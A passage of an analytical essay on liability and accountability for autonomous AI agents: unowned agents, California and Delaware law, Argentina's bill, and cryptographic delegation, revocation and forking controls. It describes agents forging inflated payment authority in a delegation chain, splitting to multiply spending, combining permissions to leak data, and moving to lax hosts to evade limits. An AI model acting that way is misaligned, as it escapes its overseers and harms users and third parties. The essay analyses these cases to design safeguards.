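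### When nobody claims the agent

If nobody ever claims the agent, the person who started it is still the most likely to be liable, for the same reasons as before. The difficulty is finding that person, as it was for Scott Shambaugh, because the operator of the agent in his case stayed anonymous.

A California law removes one defence they might use if someone does find them. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still offer other defences, including evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that it wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was at fault. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of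 Commerce opposed the bill.

Air Canada made an argument of this type in a dispute over wrong advice from its chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to compensate the customer, without needing a special statute.

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition narrow but targeted. It creates no new duty and doesn't decide how to divide liability between the developer and the user. The café would still have to prove negligence. A defendant can't argue that the agent came up with the poisoning by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen that it would, which may bring back part of the old excuse.

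The agent provider is often the easiest defendant to find. It has an address and probably some money, and as a developer it can't use the autonomy defence in California. A victim would have to show that the provider was careless, or perhaps that its product was defective. If the baker had assembled the agent from open-source software and run it on her own laptop, there might be no provider to sue.

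The host that admitted the agent is harder to sue in the United States. For defamation, a federal law, Section 230, generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else wrote. The café could argue that an ownerless agent isn't "someone else", but the host would probably have the better argument, that a person started the agent even if nobody knows who. Victims of a fake shop could accuse the host of negligence for admitting an agent without a name, but US courts are reluctant to make companies protect strangers from other people's wrongdoing. AB 316 probably wouldn't help, because a company that only hosts an agent's website has neither developed nor used the agent.

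If the person who started the agent can't be traced and neither company is at fault, the victim bears the loss. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. Services that admit unclaimed agents could pay into a similar fund, contributing more as they admit more agents. They would then bear some of the costs that unclaimed agents impose on outsiders.

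### Companies that agents run

Another approach is to make the agent, or a company that it runs, legally answerable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that this gives injured parties a specific entity to sue for damages. They also expect autonomous businesses to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States doesn't accommodate them. Nay founded the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Hadfield and colleagues add that businesses might refuse to deal with an agent-run company that they couldn't sue for breach of contract.

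Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to replace its 1972 companies law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill would let AI agents run companies that sign contracts and hold assets, and these companies would not need human shareholders. President Javier Milei argues that regulators would find such companies easier to deal with than software with no defined legal category.

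Even the bill's most autonomous type of company needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The bill releases the promoter once the company is properly registered, because the company takes over those obligations. The hotel promoters in *Kelner v Baxter*, however, stayed liable, so the wine merchant could pursue them when the company failed.

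Senator Daniel Bensusán warned in August that, despite these safeguards, nobody would answer for harm done by AI companies, as La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reports. On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government would amend the bill, which was still in a Senate committee, to require a responsible human or legal person behind every automated company. That would leave a gap, because the legal person could be another company with no money. A rival bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies would close it by requiring every company to have at least one responsible, identifiable human domiciled in Argentina.

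Delaware's draft, dated 2 June 2026, is more detailed. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), that is managed by an AI agent and can sue and be sued in its own name. AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

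An agent couldn't set up an AIC for itself. A person or company must become its only member, a role similar to a sole shareholder's, and sign a public certificate that names them. If the member dies or goes bankrupt and the AIC is left without a member, it dissolves. A person who takes over as member becomes liable for all the previous member's obligations. If the baker's agent had been running an AIC, the AIC would owe Monday's debt no matter who became its member on Tuesday.

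The draft also covers state of mind, which matters in fraud and some defamation cases. Courts would presume that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. The café's lawyers wouldn't have to prove the agent's actual knowledge or intent.

### The empty company

Hadfield and colleagues warn that owners could evade liability by shifting it onto an agent. New York taxi owners once used companies in a similar way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian sued over an accident with a cab whose owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone didn't make the owner personally liable. An owner of risky agents could likewise put each one in its own company.

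Delaware's main protection is a capital requirement. If *M* is the minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, an AIC must satisfy both of these conditions:

```
total assets > total liabilities, including contingent ones + M
cash and cash equivalents >= M
```

If *M* were $100,000, an AIC that owed $40,000 would need more than $140,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or the equivalent. It must also have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. The member normally doesn't owe the AIC's debts, but this protection weakens if the AIC had too little capital when the harm occurred. The member is also liable for using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, and for allowing business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

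The draft is unclear about who pays after a large loss. Suppose an AIC's agent causes $2 million of damage. One provision protects the member from the AIC's debts. Another requires the member to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this. The $2 million counts as a liability, so the member might have to contribute that much and more, which would make the protection worth very little. If courts gave priority to the protection instead, victims might get only what the AIC already had. Legislators should settle this before they pass the bill.

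Even a clear duty to add money only helps if the member can pay. Individuals can't apply to join the trial, so every member would be a Delaware entity, which could itself be a limited liability company. The applicant must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the continuing duty concerns the AIC's capital rather than the member's own.

Much therefore depends on how strictly officials run the trial. They can reject applicants, and each new use of an agent needs a separate application, which would make the taxi owner's scheme harder to copy. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the programme wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. That official would also set *M*, and a low figure would attract more companies but leave victims with less.

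Critics of the Argentine bill also doubt that liability would deter an algorithm. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap that company law is supposed to prevent. A capital requirement partly answers these objections, because the capital can compensate victims whether or not the agent fears punishment. But lawmakers could require a deposit or insurance from the people who run agents without creating a new kind of company. Hadfield and colleagues themselves doubt that legal personhood is necessary, because existing law on negligence, property and companies can already apply to the people behind an agent.

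## What changes when agents multiply and delegate

A court that can find the people behind a single agent can work out who is liable for it. That is harder when the agent is one of thousands, or when another agent created it.

### Counting agents without an owner

Suppose *r* agents register at a service every hour, and each one either gets an owner or loses its account within *T* hours. Every account without an owner is then at most *T* hours old, so there are at most *r* × *T* of them at once.

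A service that constantly registered anonymous agents at WorkOS's suggested cap of 100 an hour would have at most 100 unclaimed agents if each had an hour to be claimed before it expired, and at most 16,800 if each had seven days. With no time limit, the number would keep growing, by up to 876,000 a year. Moltbook accumulated 2.7 million agents without a confirmed owner in about four months.

When an organisation provisions its agents, each one starts with an owner but may later lose that owner. The number of orphaned agents at any time is roughly the total number of agents, multiplied by the share that lose their owner each year and by the average number of years before someone reassigns them or shuts them down.

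| Illustrative case | Calculation | Agents with no accountable person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 services at the cap, one-hour limit | 10,000 × 100 × 1 | 1 million |
| 10,000 services at the cap, seven-day limit | 10,000 × 100 × 168 | 168 million |
| 1 million provisioned agents, 10% lose their owner each year, three months to reassign | 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 | 25,000 |

Apart from the cap, the inputs are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the comparison. If only 200 services accepted anonymous agents, a one-hour limit would leave at most 20,000 unclaimed, fewer than the 25,000 orphans. If companies had a billion provisioned agents, they would have 25 million orphans, more than the million unclaimed agents under one-hour limits. At the earlier rough estimate of 14 agents per employee, companies would need about 70 million employees in total to have a billion agents. And if companies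 never reassigned orphans, they would accumulate from year to year, as unclaimed agents do at a service with no time limit.

The totals are also counted differently, so an agent that registers at 50 services appears 50 times among the unclaimed but only once among the orphans. A regulator comparing the totals would also need to know what the agents can do, because an unclaimed agent may only be able to read public data while an orphan may still have access to a company's payroll.

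### From a person to the agent that acts

Both counts leave out agents that other agents create. Suppose a person authorises agent A, which creates B, which creates C. A service that deals with C needs evidence of all three steps, but an ordinary delegation token covers only the first.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token that gains a signed block each time an agent delegates. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, the blocks are:

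```
Block 0  signed by the root   A may use any tool and spend $5.00
Block 1  signed by A          B may search and browse, and spend $0.50
Block 2  signed by B          C may only search, and spend $0.10
Block 3  signed by C          work finished, $0.03 spent
```

The root, the person or system that started the chain, sets an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations, three by default. Each delegating agent has to state its purpose. The service checks every signature and confirms that no block grants more than the one before it. If B tried to give C access to email, the check would fail because A never gave B that access.

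The checks add little data or delay. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and verifying a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. In a test with two calls to a language model, the procedure added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. The system rejected all 600 attacks in six categories, while ordinary signed tokens failed to block two of the categories, including delegation beyond the permitted depth. Prakash ran these tests on a single machine and hasn't deployed the system with real users.

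The spending limit applies to each token separately, and the service doesn't add up what different agents spend. A could create 20 agents with $5 each, and every token would pass the check even though the person authorised only $5 in total. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

The chain also identifies an accountable person only if its root can be connected to one. In AIP, the root can be a web domain or just a public key, so somebody still has to make that connection. If A is unclaimed, B and C have no accountable person either, even if they sign correctly. Claiming A later might not help, because B and C may have registered separately at services that have no record of the claim.

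As with a single delegation, a complete chain doesn't prove that the person wanted the particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers this gap especially serious in multi-step chains, where the person approved only a broad goal, and argues that more cryptography can't close it. For high-stakes actions, the paper suggests asking the person again or formally showing that the action falls within the original instruction.

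### When one link fails

Suppose the service can't verify B's signature because it can't find B's public key. *AGENTCAP* (2026) treats a chain as valid only if the root and every step are valid at the same moment, so the service refuses C's request. If a more lenient service accepted it, its log would show that the person authorised A and that A authorised B, but nothing would tie C to B. The person could reasonably argue that anyone might have created C.

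A false link can also pass the check. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a chain in which a patient's agent asks a hospital's agent to forward a reimbursement claim to an insurer's agent. Their system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The attack it did not reject was a test of one component, which checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but not whether one had widened another's permissions.

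In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent was dishonest. It changed the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the request. The agents all used the same secret key to protect the authorisation, so any agent that could check the record could also forge it. An investigator who trusted the record would conclude that the patient's side had authorised €9,000. Separate signatures, as in AIP, are better because the hospital can't sign as the patient.

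### Whether later work closes the gap

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reported that no deployed protocol could prove which human authorised an action at the third or fourth step of a delegation chain. They also cited a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations said they had full visibility into communication between agents.

Research prototypes have closed part of this gap. AIP, which Prakash published a month before the report, already had signatures that narrow authority at each step, and researchers have since added better rules for revocation and for copies. Donno and colleagues compared six earlier approaches and found two that combined multi-step chains with narrowing permissions, but neither had been tested on Agent-to-Agent, the common protocol they were studying.

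The gap therefore remains open in practice. To close it, companies would have to adopt the same format, and services would have to refuse agents that didn't use that format. Otsuka and colleagues point out that companies also have no standard way to match their logs when a chain crosses from one organisation to another.

### Cancelling authority down a chain

If the person withdraws A's authority, C should normally lose its authority too, and quickly. AIP has no working system for this and relies on tokens that expire within an hour. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) explains why even short expiry times may be too long for agents. An agent that makes 100 calls a second can make 6,000 unauthorised calls if its credential still works for a minute after its authority is withdrawn. At the same speed, an hour would allow 360,000.

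Parakhin's remedy is to limit a credential by number of uses instead of time. After 50 calls, say, the agent must ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if someone has revoked the agent's authority. In simulations, this allowed at most 50 unauthorised calls however fast the agent worked, compared with 500 when a cancellation notice was sent immediately but took five seconds to arrive. The drawback is that an agent making 100 calls a second has to contact the issuer twice a second. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so a chain that had grown to 1,000 agents could still make 50,000 unauthorised calls.

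It isn't always right to cut off every agent further down. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to a records agent, which delegates to a translation agent. If the scheduling agent withdraws, the records agent still has authority from the billing agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose this rule:

```
agents that lose authority =
    agents with a valid path from a root before the withdrawal
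    minus agents with a valid path from a root after it
```

Under this rule, the records agent and the translation agent both keep their authority. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn link would wrongly stop both, while a system that cancels only within one organisation would miss agents that another company runs. Of the 25 test workflows, 13 had an agent with more than one parent, and eight had agents shared between organisations. These counts don't show how common sharing is in practice, because the workflows were test cases.

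If the scheduling and billing agents withdraw together, the system has to remove both of their links to the records agent before checking whether that agent still has a parent. If it considers each withdrawal alone, it will find both times that the records agent has another parent, and will not stop it.

The rule assumes that any one parent's permission is enough, so it doesn't suit work that needs everyone's approval. It also determines only who keeps authority, so the records agent might continue the scheduling agent's task after the withdrawal, and the billing agent's owner could then be blamed. The log should therefore record which path authorised each action.

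*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that cutting off all of an agent's descendants can still miss a message or reservation that one of them has already passed to someone else. For example, if C has booked a hotel room, cancelling C's credential doesn't cancel the booking.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers the case most relevant to orphaned agents, in which an agent's credential is still valid although the standing of someone further up the chain has deteriorated. If that person has left the company or used a false name, the whole chain has no accountable person. A company that counts 25,000 orphaned agents should therefore also count the agents they created. If each created ten, the total is 275,000.

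### Copies, forks and mergers

Giving each agent one ID works only if people agree on what counts as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once with the same credential. The copies could cast many votes in a system meant to give each agent one, and they would be as hard to tell apart as agents that share a token.

Separate IDs would help the investigator but wouldn't limit what the copies could do together. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and splits into two new versions. If each version inherits the permission, the pair can spend 200. Permissions can also combine to allow something nobody authorised. If one version can read confidential data and the other can send messages outside the company, together they can leak the data.

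Their solution is to divide authority instead of copying it. When an agent splits, a central ledger retires it and activates the new versions in a single step. Each version gets its own identifier and a share of the remaining budget. If the original had 100 units and spent 40, the two versions have 60 between them. Restoring an old version also creates a new identifier, and it doesn't bring back money already spent. If someone revokes an ancestor's authority, every version descended from it loses that authority the next time it tries to act.

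Mergers are harder, and Zhu and Wang leave out agents that inherit authority from several parents. Two versions of an agent may cooperate, but they can't combine their permissions. A combined action must fit within one existing permission or get a new one. This rule would also make sense when the agents have different owners, because the new permission would have to name whoever agreed to answer for the merged agent.

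The ledger can't control actions that bypass it. Zhu and Wang's proofs assume that every protected action passes through a trusted checkpoint, which a company can arrange for its own payment system. If someone copies an agent onto a home computer and gives it different credentials, the copy operates outside that system.

These proposals concern authority and don't cover whether copies inherit a claim. It seems best to separate responsibility from permission. If an owner's agent copies itself after the claim, the owner should be recorded as responsible for the copies too. Otherwise, anyone could escape responsibility by having an agent copy itself. The copies should get their own IDs and share the original's limits. If the agent copied itself before the claim, the claim page should list the copies and let the claimant accept or refuse each one. A copy that a thief makes should not be tied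 to the owner.

Existing designs mostly don't work this way. An agent could open three temporary Cloudflare accounts, each with its own claim link, and a user who claimed one would not automatically own the other two. In SAL, an agent keeps one key for life. A copy that included the key would look exactly like the original, so it would automatically carry the owner's name, even if a thief had made it.

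In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that linking an agent to a human is enough. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Months later, investigators find that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

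One paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an agent to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the group of agents that share a goal. It argues that the law needs both, because the user may be unable to foresee or prevent what the agents do, and punishing the wrong agents deters nobody.

One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", which identifiable humans own and AI systems run. Every official action would carry the company's digital certificate, so any number of copies of an agent could work inside the company and still be traceable to its owners. Its proponents expect agents to share control only with others that have the same goals, because a careless choice could lose the company its money and computing power.

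The first part of this plan is more convincing than the second. Nobody has to count copies if all of them act through one owned company. The expectation about shared goals depends on competition eliminating badly run companies, which could take years and harm many people along the way. An agent that breaks into a neighbour's network also doesn't need to show a certificate, so the victim might be no better off.

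### How many agents one person can answer for

A person can be legally responsible for any number of agents but can supervise only a few. If checking an agent properly takes ten minutes a week, checking 14 takes over two hours and checking 100 takes more than 16 hours. The time varies greatly with the work, but a sponsor with 1,000 active agents is almost certainly relying on software to watch them.

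Companies may overestimate how well they govern their agents. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to do so, but on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents.

A cap on agents per person would make it harder to name one employee as the owner of every agent. Combined with anonymous proof that each owner is a unique human, it would also slow down an individual who wanted to run thousands of fake customers.

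A simple cap on the number of agents doesn't account for what those agents can access. Arbel and colleagues note that the AI model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task. A cap of 50 would forbid that task even if the sub-agents only read public web pages, yet allow 50 agents with access to bank accounts. But a cap that excluded sub-agents would be easy to evade. Prakash's limit of three delegations doesn't solve this, because it restricts the length of a chain but not how many sub-agents each agent can create. If every agent creates ten others, one agent can have 1,110 descendants within the limit.

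A limit on the combined power of a person's agents would work better. Zhu and Wang's ledger limits how much all the descendants of one grant may spend in total and how many may run at once. A person might be allowed any number of agents that read public pages, total spending of $500 a day, and at most five agents that can delete data or sign contracts. The owner would then gain no power by splitting an agent into several, and would know in advance the most they could lose from the agents' spending.

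Companies need a different rule, because a large company can afford to compensate the victims of 100,000 agents. It makes more sense to limit how many powerful agents one employee may sponsor than to cap the company's total. The company should also have to show that its sponsors can stop those agents. The limit should be adjustable, since good monitoring tools could let one person supervise many similar agents safely.

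### Strict services and lax ones

Limits of this kind make a service less convenient, and a stuck agent "may choose to deploy elsewhere", as Chatterjee and colleagues warned when they launched Cloudflare's temporary accounts. An agent can try ten hosting companies in seconds, so it may need only one lax company to get around the limits.

A few lax services could account for nearly all unclaimed agents. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 services in the earlier example delete unclaimed agents after an hour and the other 100 never do. If every service is always at the cap and nobody claims any agents, after a year the strict services will have 990,000 unclaimed agents and the lax ones will have 87.6 million, about 99% of the total.

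Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where employees may have useful agents that lack approved credentials. When the company blocks these agents, the employees move them to unapproved channels, where nobody logs what the agents do. The researchers conclude that any requirement strict enough to exclude untrustworthy agents will also exclude some legitimate ones whose owners lack the resources to comply, and that loosening the requirement makes everyone less secure.

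This is a good argument against needless obstacles, but it doesn't prove that strict services must lose. Cloudflare gave its warning while explaining its own product, and it provides no figures for how many agents leave. Lax services also attract spammers and people who don't pay, which costs money and can drive away good customers. An agent that needs to buy something will usually face an identity check at payment anyway.

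Strict services can also make their checks faster. Cloudflare and Stripe have designed a protocol that lets an agent open an account for its user, start a subscription and register a domain without anyone copying tokens or entering card details. Like vouching by an agent provider, this removes the login page but keeps the link to the user.

Faster checks won't help where lax services compete for users who want to avoid giving a name. Those services need a common minimum standard, which could come from a regulator or from the payment and domain companies they depend on. A time limit on unclaimed agents would be the easiest rule to check from outside, because a tester can register an agent, leave it unclaimed and see whether it still works the next day. If the 100 lax services in the example had to delete unclaimed agents after an hour, the total across all 10,000 services would fall from about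 89 million to 1 million.
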